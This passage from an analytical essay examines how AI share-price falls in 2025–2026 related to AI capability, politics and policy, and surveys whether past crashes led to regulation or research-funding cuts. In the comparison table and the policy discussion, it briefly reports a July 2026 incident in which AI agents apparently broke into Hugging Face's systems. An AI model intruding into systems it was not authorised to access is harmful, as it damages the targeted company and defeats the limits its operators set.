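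Politicians responded mainly to the warning, and several American lawmakers called for new rules. Trump spoke of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and likened AI's critics to "very negative forces" on 13 September, a day before the shares fell. Few politicians seem to have taken the fall as a sign that AI was getting weaker.

The White House's Super Intelligence Force was working on AI risks by October. The change came after the July attack, the resignation, the essay and talks with China, and an event study can't separate their effects. The change is reasonable evidence for the first half of the political route, in which news of dangerous capability changes what officials do, but we can infer much less from it about money for safety research.

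Changes in public opinion are harder to date. Quinnipiac's September poll found widespread fear for human survival, but without a matching poll from August, nobody can tell how much of that fear was new. Annenberg's second set of interviews ended on 19 July, days after news of the Hugging Face attack. Interviewing the same people again would show how their opinions have changed since then.

### The midterm elections, November 2026

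On 3 November 2026, Democrats won both houses of Congress and several important governorships. Mint's *Will tighter AI regulation slow Big Tech spending?* singled out Ohio, Georgia and Texas, where companies were planning large data centres and the incoming governors had promised more oversight. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa had campaigned for an immediate moratorium on new data centres. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) reports that voters in ten states considered 41 ballot measures on data centres and backed some form of restriction or ban in all but one.

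The next day, 4 November, the broad market rose while chip and data-centre shares fell. *Wall Street ends higher after Democrats win Congress; data center stocks tumble*, by Reuters' Randewich and Chauhan, reported that the S&P 500 rose 1.6 per cent and the Nasdaq Composite 1.4 per cent, while an index of chip makers fell 3.1 per cent and the data-centre operator Hut 8 fell 23 per cent. Microsoft rose 6.7 per cent and Amazon 6.1 per cent because investors thought slower construction would save the two companies money. This split explains why *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026) described a celebration, while *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, called 5 November the second straight day of selling in AI shares.

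On 5 November, investors sold nearly everything connected with AI. The Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies, fell 6.4 per cent. Associated Press' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/5/2026* (2026) reports falls of 5.5 per cent for the Nasdaq Composite and 4.4 per cent for the S&P 500, which had its worst day since April 2025. Nvidia lost about 9 per cent and AMD 17 per cent.

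Reuters put the Nasdaq 100's total loss at $2.5 trillion, while APA's *US-Börsen schwach* (2026) and Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) put it at $2.3 trillion. Gioino's figure of $3 trillion probably covers a wider group of companies. The Reuters figure is the most suitable for the Nasdaq 100, and the percentage fall isn't in dispute.

In this episode, politics moved market prices. Nam reported in *Fears of an AI crackdown after midterms spark $2 trillion rout* that investors feared both new AI rules and opposition to data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity due to open in America in 2028. Rising interest rates can't explain the day's fall, since the yield on ten-year American government bonds dropped from 4.90 to 4.84 per cent. That day's figures on unemployment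 claims and productivity were also encouraging.

The elections nevertheless hit a market that was already weak. ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 10/22/2026* (2026) reported that AI shares had pulled the Nasdaq Composite down 2.6 per cent on 22 October. The Nasdaq 100 was in a correction before the vote. Some of the companies that suffered most had borrowed heavily. On 5 November, the yearly cost of insuring debt issued by the cloud company CoreWeave reached a record of about 12.7 per cent of the sum insured. The same election result might have done much less damage if interest rates had been low.

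The size of the effect also depends heavily on the period measured. The Nasdaq Composite closed at about 25,372 on election day, and the changes from that level were as follows.

| Window from the close on 3 November | Nasdaq Composite at the end | Change |
|---|---|---|
| To 4 November | 25,737 | +1.4% |
| To 5 November | 24,315 | −4.2% |
| To 6 November | 24,579 | −3.1% |
| To 12 November | 25,366 | 0.0% |
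| To 4 December | 24,187 | −4.7% |

Technology shares were down sharply on 5 November, around the election, but the index had recovered the entire loss a week later. By December, so much else had happened that the final row is almost no evidence of the election's effect. Companies that build and equip data centres may have suffered more lasting losses than the index as a whole.

On 5 November, the day share prices fell, METR published its assessment of faster progress at Anthropic, which was some of the year's best evidence that AI capability was rising. The technology had not got worse, and anyone who took the fall as news about capability would have been badly misled.

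Politicians mostly saw the election result as a verdict on data centres. Trump continued to defend them. *Newsweek* found that members of Congress who supported data centres were more likely to lose their seats. Mollman reports this finding but notes that Republicans were much more supportive of data centres than Democrats. Republicans lost heavily, so supporters of data centres would have lost more often even if no voter had cared about the issue. The ballot measures are better evidence because voters were deciding directly about data centres.

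Those votes may slow construction, which could slow AI development, but they didn't fund safety work. The new Congress would not meet until January. The University of Michigan's interviews from before and after the election are close to an event study, but they don't show whether voters' opinion of AI improved or worsened.

### The Anthropic listing and the fall that followed

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each and began trading on 19 November. The sale eventually raised $93.5 billion and made donors' Anthropic shares easier to value and sell. Investors had hoped it would revive other AI shares too. Anthropic's shares closed their first day 17 per cent above the sale price, but the S&P 500 fell 2 per cent, its sixth loss in a row, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026). Investors evidently wanted Anthropic's shares but still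 doubted the rest of the industry.

Shares fell much further the next day. The Nasdaq Composite lost 5.3 per cent, Nvidia 14 per cent and Anthropic 8.5 per cent (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). By then, Nvidia had fallen 47.5 per cent since 6 October, and the Nasdaq Composite 17.9 per cent.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November during a scandal, and on 20 November Reuters reported that regulators were examining the company's accounting. Because Nvidia is so large and supplies so much of the industry, people could easily mistake these company-specific problems for a collapse of confidence in AI.

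La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/12/2026* (2026) reported that when Huang resigned, Nvidia's shares fell 14 per cent and then recovered half the loss, while other AI chip shares rose. Investors treated the resignation as bad news for Nvidia and perhaps good news for its competitors. On 20 November, by contrast, the chip makers AMD and Marvell were each down more than 8 per cent during trading, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Suspicion about Nvidia's accounts might have spread to its customers and suppliers, but a fall that broad probably had other causes as well.

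The market fall had several possible explanations. Investors doubted that AI spending, by some estimates more than $1 trillion in 2026, would pay off soon enough. They also expected tighter limits on chip exports to Asia. A short seller, an investor who profits when a share falls, had accused AMD of letting its software reach companies under American sanctions. AMD said it complied with the law. The price war between Anthropic and OpenAI also mattered. Niles calculated that their combined revenue grew 48 per cent in the third quarter, down from 75 per cent in the second, while their combined losses rose from $7.9 billion to about $8.4 billion.

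Most of these concerns are about who will profit from AI. Nvidia had just reported strong demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. Even the sceptical investors in these accounts didn't claim that models had stopped improving. No single cause explains the fall, but a stall in technical progress is among the least likely causes.

Anthropic's shares fell below $83 on 24 November and touched $73.85 the next day. CNA's *Anthropic shakes off post-IPO slump to surpass debut opening price* reported that Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, had each sold shares worth more than $280 million to the banks running the listing, adding to the pressure on the share price. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported that the shares then rallied for six sessions to a record $122.18 on 3 December. They closed that day at $121.04, according to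 UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

Anthropic's abilities can't have changed nearly that much in eight days. Part of the recovery may have come from funds that copy share indexes, which buy whatever the index contains, regardless of anyone's opinion of AI. The analytics firm Intropic estimated that such funds might buy up to 30 per cent of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year.

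The wider market recovered less. AI shares fell sharply again on 4 December, and the Nasdaq Composite closed at 24,186.78, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Friday 12/4/2026* (2026). The index was about 12 per cent below its October record but 4.1 per cent up on the year, so the fall was not yet an AI crash.

Some campaigners treated the market fall as the start of a crash. On 20 November, Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors the American government, demanded that politicians rule out a bailout for AI companies, Common Dreams reported. Waters and Casar had introduced their resolution against bailouts three weeks earlier, so the fall gave more publicity to an existing demand. Congress questioned Huang, whom Nvidia had reinstated, for 12 hours on 1 December. Congressional leaders called him evasive, according to La Nación's *How major US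 stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026), but the hearing followed a scandal at one company and is poor evidence of what Congress thought about AI progress.

### The five episodes compared

The last column lists what came afterwards, whether or not the episode caused it.

| Episode | Capability evidence | Price change | Political reading | Policy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | Close to OpenAI's o1, at low reported cost | Nvidia −17% on 27 January | A challenge from China | Device bans and a bill to cut AI ties with China |
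| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR's time horizon roughly on trend | Nasdaq Composite at a record the next day | Sacks: predictions of rapid take-off were wrong | An order against state AI laws, in line with earlier policy |
| Hugging Face attack and call to slow down, July–September 2026 | Agents broke into a real company's systems | Nvidia −3.3% on 14 September | Lawmakers wanted rules; Trump attacked AI's critics | Super Intelligence Force at work by October |
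| Midterm elections, November 2026 | METR reported faster progress at Anthropic | Nasdaq 100 −6.4% on 5 November, after the vote | Voters opposed data centres | State and local limits on data centres; a moratorium promised in Texas |
| Anthropic listing, November 2026 | No reported technical setback | Nasdaq Composite −5.3% on 20 November; Anthropic at a record by 3 December | Campaigners warned against a bailout | No clear change by early December |

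## Regulation after earlier technology bubbles

By early December 2026, the fall in AI shares had produced no clear change in the law, but legislation usually takes much longer than a month. Congress took more than three and a half years after the crash of October 1929 to pass the first federal law on the sale of new securities (shares, bonds and similar investments). Enough time has passed since earlier booms to test the common claim that crashes bring regulation, and to see what the regulation was for. Its purpose matters because a law against misleading investors does little to stop an AI system from hurting people.

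### Do laws follow crashes?

In 1997, the legal historian Stuart Banner concluded that most major securities laws in England and the United States had come right after crashes. His article, *What Causes New Securities Regulation?*, compares the dates of falls in share prices with those of new and proposed securities laws over 300 years. In eighteenth-century England, prices fell in 1720, 1733–34, 1746–48, 1753–56, 1758–62 and the early 1770s, and Parliament considered new rules during or soon after every fall except that of 1758–62. In the United States, New York passed a law after the crash of 1792, and Congress passed the federal securities laws after the crash of 1929.

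Banner did no statistical test, but his dates allow a rough one. In about 24 of the 54 years from 1720 to 1773, prices were falling or had fallen the year before. If we count 1771 and 1773 as one episode, Parliament considered new rules five times. The probability that five randomly timed episodes would all land in those years is about

(24/54)⁵ ≈ 2 per cent

Coincidence is therefore unlikely, though some of the dates are vague.

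Banner's explanation is that people have always suspected that share trading is a kind of gambling or fraud. While prices rise, too many people are making money for that suspicion to have much political force. A crash turns some of the market's supporters into critics, and bills that had no chance before begin to pass. Roberta Romano of Yale Law School gives some modern evidence for this in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005). In 15 American polls between 1990 and 2003, the share of people with a great deal of confidence in big business tended to rise and fall with the S&P 500 (correlation between 0.55 and 0.59).

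Banner called his finding a general trend and acknowledged that some crashes had led to no new law. After American share prices fell by more than a fifth in one day in October 1987, Congress passed only a modest law on market trading, three years later. Some regulation came before any crash. Banner's book *Anglo-American securities regulation* (1998) argues that England already had a complex and moderately effective set of rules by the reign of Queen Anne, which ended in 1714.

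His article also covers only securities law, so it can't establish that crashes bring other kinds of regulation. He does find that the telegraph and the telephone transformed share trading without setting off a burst of new securities rules.

Later researchers disagree about how far the pattern extends. Skeel (2013) claims that nearly all major federal regulation of American companies and finance resulted from crises. *Financial Crises and Legislation* (Conti-Brown and Ohlrogge, 2022) tested this by ranking laws with a citation method similar to how search engines rank web pages. The claim fitted securities laws well but banking laws much less well.

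Romano disputed their choice of laws. In *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?* (2024), she examined 25 important banking laws from 1927 to 2010. She classed a law as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three financial crises or within two years of its end. Ten laws met that definition. She found that the crisis-driven laws came in clusters, but this follows largely from her definition, which confines them to three blocks of years.

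Her other test is more convincing because it uses all 25 laws. It estimates the chance of a new law in any given year as

P(law) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × crisis))

where crisis equals 1 in a crisis period and 0 otherwise. Her estimate of b was 1.35, which means that a crisis multiplied the odds of a new law by e^1.35, or nearly four. A result that strong would arise by chance about 1 per cent of the time. So crises make banking laws more likely, even though most of the laws on Romano's list came at other times.

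*The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven American laws from 1913 to 2020 and finds that close elections, a bank merger and a pandemic also set off major legislation. It argues that nobody can reliably predict which events will do so.

Scandals may matter as much as prices in prompting regulation. *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* compares the timing of regulation with that of more than 2,000 scandals in 26 countries over more than 200 years. Scandals tended to come before regulation, but Hail reports in *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals?* that regulation also tended to come before new scandals. Scandals often come to light when prices fall, so it is hard to tell which of the two led legislators to act.

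### Five booms and their laws

The table lists the main laws around five booms. It separates laws on finance from laws on the technology's own hazards and nuisances.

| Boom | Share or asset prices peaked | Laws on finance | Laws on the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Sea Company and its imitators, Britain | Summer 1720 | Bubble Act, June 1720; seizure of directors' wealth, 1721 | None |
| Railways, Britain | Summer 1845 | Company registration, 1844; standard railway accounts, 1868 | Inspection, 1840 and 1842; brakes and signals, 1889 |
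| Radio, electricity and aviation, United States | September 1929 | Securities laws, 1933 and 1934; electricity holding companies, 1935 | Aircraft and pilots, 1926; radio licences, 1927 |
| Internet, United States | March 2000 | Sarbanes–Oxley Act, July 2002 | Children's online privacy, 1998; junk email, 2003 |
| Cryptocurrency, European Union and United States | November 2021 | EU rules, agreed in June 2022 and adopted in May 2023; American law on stablecoins, July 2025 | New York's limits on mining, passed in June 2022 and signed that November |

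**The South Sea Bubble.** The South Sea Company was a British trading company that took over much of the national debt in 1720. Some of the smaller companies formed that year promised new inventions, but buying South Sea shares was not a bet on a technology. The Bubble Act banned companies from raising money from the public without a charter. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), the Columbia law professor John Coffee describes the Act as an infuriated Parliament's overreaction to the crash.

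Parliament passed the Bubble Act in June 1720, before the peak, according to the encyclopedia article *Bubble Act*. The South Sea Company's shares didn't collapse until September, when they fell 80 per cent from their peak (Financial History, 2020), so the Act could not have been a response to the crash. The magazine Financial History attributes much of June's frenzy to the approaching ban. On 8 June, one company advertised for investors without saying what it would do.

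In *The Bubble Act*, Harris (1994) found direct evidence that the South Sea Company helped bring about the law, which restricted the company's rivals for investors' money. Special interests also shaped another part of the Act, which gave exclusive charters to two marine insurers. The historian Robin Pearson explains that the stated reason for these charters was to protect merchants whose insurers might go bankrupt.

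People now often assume that the Act banned all joint-stock companies (companies owned by shareholders), according to *‘Mr Morice is said to appear at the head’*, a study of a slave-trading company planned that summer. Harris thought the law's effects were limited. Paul (2023), in *Introduction*, finds his case persuasive for England but leaves open whether it holds for Scotland and the British Empire.

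After the crash, Parliament punished the South Sea directors by seizing much of their wealth in 1721. It had passed the Bubble Act during the boom, and it repealed the main part of the Act during another share boom, in July 1825, five months before a banking panic.

**British railways.** Railway shares roughly doubled between early 1843 and the summer of 1845, but had lost well over half their value by 1850. Parliament had started to regulate railway safety before this boom. An 1840 law made companies report serious accidents and admit government inspectors, and an 1842 law let officials delay the opening of a dangerous line. In December 1841, a train ran into a landslip at Sonning, near Reading, killing at least eight passengers in open wagons. An 1844 law then required new railways to provide a cheap daily train with seats protected from the weather.

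Parliament also passed some financial rules before the peak. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844 required many companies to register and file balance sheets, and *Corporate Scandals and Regulation* links it to earlier business failures. Legislators in the 1840s also had some experience of what could go wrong, because a smaller railway boom had ended in 1836–37.

The crash produced little lasting law. In 1846, Parliament made it easier to wind up failed railway schemes. In 1849, shareholders' inquiries revealed that George Hudson, the leading railway promoter, had paid dividends out of capital, and a House of Lords committee called for independent audits. But Parliament did not impose standard railway accounts until 1868, 23 years after the peak. By then, most of Britain's main lines were open, and another financial crisis, in 1866, had exposed the weakness of several railway companies.

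The American boom of the 1920s, which included radio, electricity and aviation, best fits the popular story that regulation follows a crash. Share prices peaked in September 1929, crashed in October and reached their lowest point in July 1932. The Radio Corporation of America, the leading radio company, lost more than 95 per cent of its market value. Congress then passed the Securities Act in May 1933, which made companies disclose information to buyers of new securities, and the Securities Exchange Act in June 1934, which created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to police the markets. A third law, in 1935, broke up many of the holding companies through which a few financiers controlled electricity suppliers with little money of their own.

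Congress had already regulated aircraft and radio. A 1926 law introduced federal licences for pilots and safety certificates for aircraft, and a 1927 law introduced a new radio licensing system after stations began drowning out one another's broadcasts. Many people in both industries wanted these laws because passengers avoided dangerous aircraft and interference spoiled programmes for listeners. In 1934, Congress moved radio licensing to a new agency but kept most of the earlier rules.

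The dot-com crash began after the Nasdaq Composite peaked on 10 March 2000. Enron, an energy trader that had expanded into internet services, went bankrupt in December 2001 after revelations of accounting fraud. The telecommunications company WorldCom admitted in June 2002 that its accounts were false and went bankrupt on 21 July. President George W. Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act nine days later. The Act made executives certify their companies' accounts, required independent audit committees, created a board to oversee auditors and restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients.

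None of this governed the internet. The law on children's online privacy came in October 1998, during the boom. The law on junk email came in December 2003, after internet shares had crashed but while junk email was still increasing. Both problems were real, and neither depended on the price of internet shares.

**Crypto.** Bitcoin peaked in November 2021, and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had also funded AI safety work, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. The main terms of the European Union's main crypto law were settled before the bankruptcy. The Commission proposed the law in September 2020, partly because of Facebook's plans for a digital currency, and negotiators agreed on the main terms in June 2022. EU governments gave it final approval in May 2023.

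FTX's collapse may even have delayed legislation in the United States. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had prominently supported a Senate bill to regulate crypto trading, and the bill lost momentum when he was disgraced. Congress passed its first major crypto law in July 2025, the week bitcoin reached a new record. The law requires issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, to hold safe assets in reserve. Much of the industry wanted the law, as the South Sea Company had wanted the Bubble Act.

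Of the five booms, only the American ones of the 1920s and 1990s clearly ended in a crash that was followed by a major new finance law. The Bubble Act passed before the South Sea crash, railway accounting rules came long after the railway crash, and the crypto laws were either under way before the crypto crash or passed during the next boom.

### Finance laws follow crashes and safety laws follow accidents

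One way to tell whether a law governs a technology or its financing is to ask whether the law would still have a purpose if nobody had sold shares in the technology. A law on railway brakes governs the technology, because brakes would still matter if the government had owned every train. A rule about balance sheets governs finance. Crypto laws are harder to classify because the technology is itself a way of handling money, though New York's limits on mining addressed pollution from power plants and would have been useful at any bitcoin price.

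By this test, the laws that Parliament and Congress passed in response to financial crashes were overwhelmingly about finance. Railway safety is a likely source of counterexamples, because trains killed many people and railway shares fell sharply at times. Britain's strongest railway safety law of the nineteenth century passed in 1889, after a fatal accident in a year with no financial crash in the railways. On 12 June, part of an overcrowded excursion train ran backwards down a hill near Armagh, in Ireland, and hit another train, killing about 80 people. By 30 August, Parliament had passed the law, which let officials require automatic brakes and safer signalling on passenger lines.

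The laws that look more like counterexamples had causes other than a bubble's collapse. In August 1846, a year after railway shares peaked, Parliament passed a technical law setting a standard width for new railway tracks, but this followed an inquiry that had begun in July 1845, near the height of the boom. The 1868 law on railway accounts also required long-distance trains to give passengers a way to alert the crew. The lack of one had caused public alarm after a murder on a London train in 1864.

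The US Congress passed its first law on inspecting steamboat boilers in July 1838, the year after a severe financial panic. A series of explosions was a more direct cause than the panic, including one on the steamboat *Moselle* in April 1838 that killed well over 100 people. A researcher who compared only the dates of crashes and safety laws would miss this.

These cases are too few to prove a rule, and a longer search might find a clear exception. But there is a good reason for the pattern. A financial crash harms people who bought shares or lent money, and the most visible culprits are promoters, bankers and accountants. Legislators who want to help the victims or punish the culprits will naturally start with finance, whereas after deaths and injuries they start with engineering and inspection.

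AI politics in 2026 followed roughly the same division. Waters and Casar responded to fears of a financial crash with a resolution on bailouts, and the White House's Super Intelligence Force took up dangers such as cyberattacks after the Hugging Face break-in. A crash could still help a safety law pass, because it might weaken the companies that oppose the law and give campaigners a chance to revive old proposals that have little to do with it.

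Romano describes both effects after Enron. The scandal weakened the political influence of business and the accounting profession. It also helped pass a stalled campaign finance bill, although Enron's political donations had not caused its bankruptcy. Congress might similarly respond to a market crash by passing a law on AI testing. Campaigners would need a bill ready, and legislators would need to believe, or find it convenient to say, that AI testing was connected to the crash.

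### Are laws passed after crashes any good?

A crash could make safety legislation more likely but worse. Romano argues that this happened to corporate law in 2002. In her account, Congress passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act amid a media frenzy shortly before an election, using proposals that campaigners had promoted for years. Published research already suggested that several of these proposals would do little for investors, but legislators missed or ignored it.

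She also points to the cost for small companies. In a survey of finance executives, companies with yearly revenue above $5 billion expected to pay outsiders an average of $2.9 million to meet the Act's rules on internal controls, the checks that keep a company's accounts accurate. Those with revenue below $25 million expected to pay $222,200, a share of revenue about 15 times as large as that of the biggest companies. But only ten of the smaller companies replied, and some of the cost may have been a one-time expense for setting up new systems.

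Romano is less persuasive on the laws of the 1930s. She acknowledges that they followed years of hearings and an election, so haste can't explain them. She objects that they did not address the main cause of the Depression, bad monetary policy, and that their benefits have probably not justified their costs. But a law that makes companies tell investors the truth can be worthwhile even if it doesn't end a depression.

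Coffee accepts that rushed laws often contain mistakes. He agrees that the rules on internal controls were too expensive for small companies, and notes that Congress and regulators soon relaxed them. But he disagrees with Romano about the alternative, because he thinks legislators who waited for a calmer time would usually pass nothing. His paper *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) argues that investors are numerous, scattered and badly organised, while financial companies are rich and well organised, and that only a crisis makes voters angry enough to overcome that advantage.

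Once the public loses interest, the industry lobbies to weaken the law. Coffee calls this rise and fall the "Regulatory Sine Curve". His main example is the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis. The Act set stricter rules for banks with assets above $50 billion, and Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Coffee thought $50 billion was probably too low and $250 billion might be too high. Regulators drafted rules on bankers' bonuses but had not adopted them when he wrote. The securities laws of the 1930s lasted much longer, perhaps because the public had a clearer idea of whom to blame.

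In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano expects the opposite problem, a "one-way regulatory ratchet" in which each crisis adds rules that are hard to remove. Repeal faces the same obstacles in Congress as a new law, and large companies may come to like rules that keep out smaller competitors. In 2015, the head of the investment bank Goldman Sachs compared regulation to a moat around its business.

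Dodd–Frank partly supports both Romano and Coffee. Most of the law survived, as Romano would expect, but Congress and regulators weakened many of its requirements, as Coffee would expect. Whether a researcher finds a ratchet or erosion therefore depends on whether they count laws or examine enforcement. For a new safety rule, enforcement matters more, because a testing requirement protects people only if it is enforced.

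The two also disagree less about the quality of crisis-driven laws than their language suggests. Romano's 2024 paper found that crisis-driven banking laws contained more regulation and were more complex than other banking laws, but she cautions that this doesn't make them bad policy, since financial crises are very expensive. She wants Congress to review such laws regularly once it knows more. Romano adds in *The Crisis Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* (2025) that media attention to banking was higher before crisis-driven laws than before others, which would give legislators more reason to pass a large law.

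Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, defends the Sarbanes–Oxley Act more directly. He concedes that Congress drafted it unevenly and did not examine it in the usual way, but says it appears to have improved how companies are run. When he wrote, there was no conclusive data on whether some of its provisions were worth their cost.

These arguments are a stronger case for preparing laws before a crisis than for avoiding laws afterwards. Romano and Coffee both describe political entrepreneurs, people who promote a proposal until events make it possible to pass. So the quality of a rushed law depends heavily on how well its supporters tested their ideas beforehand.

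### Carlota Perez's turning point

Carlota Perez, an economist who studies technological change, gives crashes a much larger role. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), she describes five technological revolutions since the 1770s, including the age of railways, the age of cars and mass production, and the age of computers and telecommunications. She thinks each takes roughly half a century to spread through the economy, in three stages:

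- During installation, investors pour money into the new technology, build its infrastructure and eventually create a bubble.
- At the turning point, usually after a crash, governments restrain finance and adapt laws and institutions to the technology.
- During deployment, businesses and households use the technology widely, and its benefits reach more people.

In Perez's theory, regulation comes after the crash and before the technology's widest use. Her view of regulation is also much broader than Banner's, since the new institutions can include welfare programmes, labour laws and public investment as well as securities rules. The turning point may last for years, and Perez thinks a good outcome depends on political choices.

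The 1930s are her best example. A boom ended in a crash, the United States reformed its financial system and expanded the role of government, and mass production brought widespread prosperity after the Second World War. But the war and wartime government spending make it hard to tell how much of that prosperity came from the reforms.

The railways fit Perez's theory less well. British railway inspection began before the crash of the 1840s, and standardised accounts for railway companies came well after large numbers of people had started using trains. Perez could reply that other reforms of the 1840s, such as freer trade, mattered more. That argument is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because almost any period contains some reform that could count as the turning point.

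Perez's theory also has difficulty explaining the internet. By her theory, the dot-com crash should have led to a turning point, but another boom, in housing and finance, followed within a few years and ended in the 2008 crash. In a 2009 article, Perez called the two episodes a double bubble and treated both as part of the same transition. Critics can fairly object that if a turning point can be extended after the event, the theory gives little guidance about when the next stage will begin. Meanwhile, broadband, smartphones and social media spread widely without a comprehensive new system of regulation.

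Other economists doubt that there is a regular pattern. Nathan Rosenberg and Claudio Frischtak, in *Technological Innovation and Long Waves* (1984), argued that theories of this kind had not shown why major innovations should cluster at regular intervals. Their objection also applies to Perez's later book. Five revolutions are a small sample, and historians disagree about when each began.

The theory also doesn't clearly imply that an AI crash would be a turning point. In a 2024 essay, *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez treated AI as part of the existing revolution in information technology rather than the start of a new one. On that view, the technology's installation period began in the 1970s, and governments are already decades late in adapting to it. They could start adapting at any time, whether or not AI shares crash.

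## Research budgets after earlier technology booms

A government can end a field of research by not renewing its grants, and governments have stopped funding parts of AI research this way more than once. Popular accounts of these "AI winters" suggest that an AI crash would reduce funding for every kind of AI research, including work on safety.

History is an imperfect test of that idea. Governments paid for most AI research until the 1980s, so the early cuts followed committee reports rather than falls in share prices. Private investors mattered much more in the later booms in internet companies, clean energy and genomics. For genomics, nanotechnology and nuclear power, governments also funded research into their risks, so that spending can be compared with the rest.

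### The ALPAC report on machine translation

In the 1950s and early 1960s, the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency paid for research on translating Russian documents by computer. They were disappointed by the progress, and in April 1964 they set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, notes that two of the committee's members had worked on machine translation and lost faith in it. Active researchers gave evidence but were not members.

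ALPAC considered only whether machine translation would soon save money or meet a practical need, although it could have supported the research as an interesting scientific problem. It found little need, since the government had no vacant translator posts and one agency used about 300 of its 4,000 contract translators in an average month. The Air Force's computer system, which relied on human editors, took 109 days to deliver a document, while outside contractors took at least 65 days.

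On cost, ALPAC counted the readers' time as well as the translators' fees. In a simplified version of its calculation, unedited machine output is cheaper only if

n < (H − M) / r

where n is the number of readers, H is the cost of a human translation, M is the cost of a machine translation, and r is the cost of the extra time each reader needs for the machine version. The psychologist John Carroll, a member of the committee, ran tests which suggested that machine output took about twice as long to read. On that assumption, ALPAC put the limit at about 20 readers.

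In its November 1966 report, ALPAC saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". Some of its evidence was more mixed. When 22 translators tried correcting machine output, eight found it harder than ordinary translation, eight found it easier and six found little difference, but the report quoted at length one who disliked it. ALPAC also compared the output of four systems, two of them still experimental, with sentences from a 1954 demonstration system built to translate a restricted set. Hutchins still thinks ALPAC was right that the translations were poor. His main complaint is that it considered only the American government's need for Russian documents and ignored business and other languages.

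ALPAC said the government had spent about $20 million in ten years. The National Academies' *Government Support of Machine-Translation Research* lists $11.9 million from the armed services, $6.6 million from the NSF and $1.3 million from the CIA. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer to the truth, because the total includes computer equipment, some unrelated linguistics and the $59,000 cost of ALPAC itself.

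Yearly funding was also unstable long before the report. The Air Force spent $1.5 million in 1959, $561,000 in 1962, just over $2 million in 1964 and $680,000 in 1965. The project at Georgetown University, whose system ALPAC criticised by name, had received nothing since 1963. According to Hutchins (2014), the sponsors were already worried about the lack of progress when they appointed the committee. Its report then gave them an authoritative reason to stop funding the work.

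The breakdown ends in 1965, so the size of the later cut is uncertain. Hutchins says substantial American funding stopped for about 20 years, although projects at Wayne State University and the University of Texas survived until 1972 and 1975 respectively. ALPAC had not wanted to end all research on computers and language, and Pierce asked the NSF to fund computational linguistics on a fairly large scale. But the public and other scientists mostly remembered that machine translation had failed.

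### What Lighthill was asked to do

The best-known verdict on AI in Britain came from Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician who was an expert on fluid flow and had no background in AI. He wrote his report in 1972 for the Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science, which published it the following year. The council wanted help deciding on requests for AI funding, according to *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, a hostile response to the report by John McCarthy, one of the field's founders.

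Lighthill divided AI into three parts. He approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but was much harsher about the work meant to connect the two, especially building general-purpose robots. He also found disappointments in automation, such as in programs that prove mathematical theorems, and blamed the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten choices at each step of a proof, every extra step multiplies the number of possible proofs by ten. A computer a thousand times as fast can then search only three steps further.

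He praised SHRDLU, a program by Terry Winograd that discussed and rearranged simulated blocks in response to typed English, but warned that one success proved little. His caution was justified, since Winograd later said that he had carefully scripted the famous demonstration and that the program never worked reliably.

Agar's *What is science for?* (2020) uses Lighthill's papers to reinterpret the report. Agar argues that it applied Lighthill's career-long view that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. He also found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report beforehand. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls this "quite a strong steer" and says the council was worried about costs.

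The historian Thomas Haigh goes further, saying in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM) that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at the University of Edinburgh, Britain's leading AI centre. If so, the report was partly a way to settle a dispute about one laboratory, which makes it weaker evidence that disappointment with AI caused the cuts.

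Michie complained for years that Lighthill had been unqualified, hasty and unwilling to consult experts, especially foreign ones. The last complaint is hard to accept in full, because Lighthill's acknowledgements list McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Winograd and other leading Americans. But McCarthy points out that Lighthill cited no specific papers. Lighthill spent 39 days on the report, according to an expenses claim that Agar found. British experts were also divided over the report, which the council published with replies. The computer scientist Roger Needham largely agreed with Lighthill in his reply, and Michie disagreed in his.

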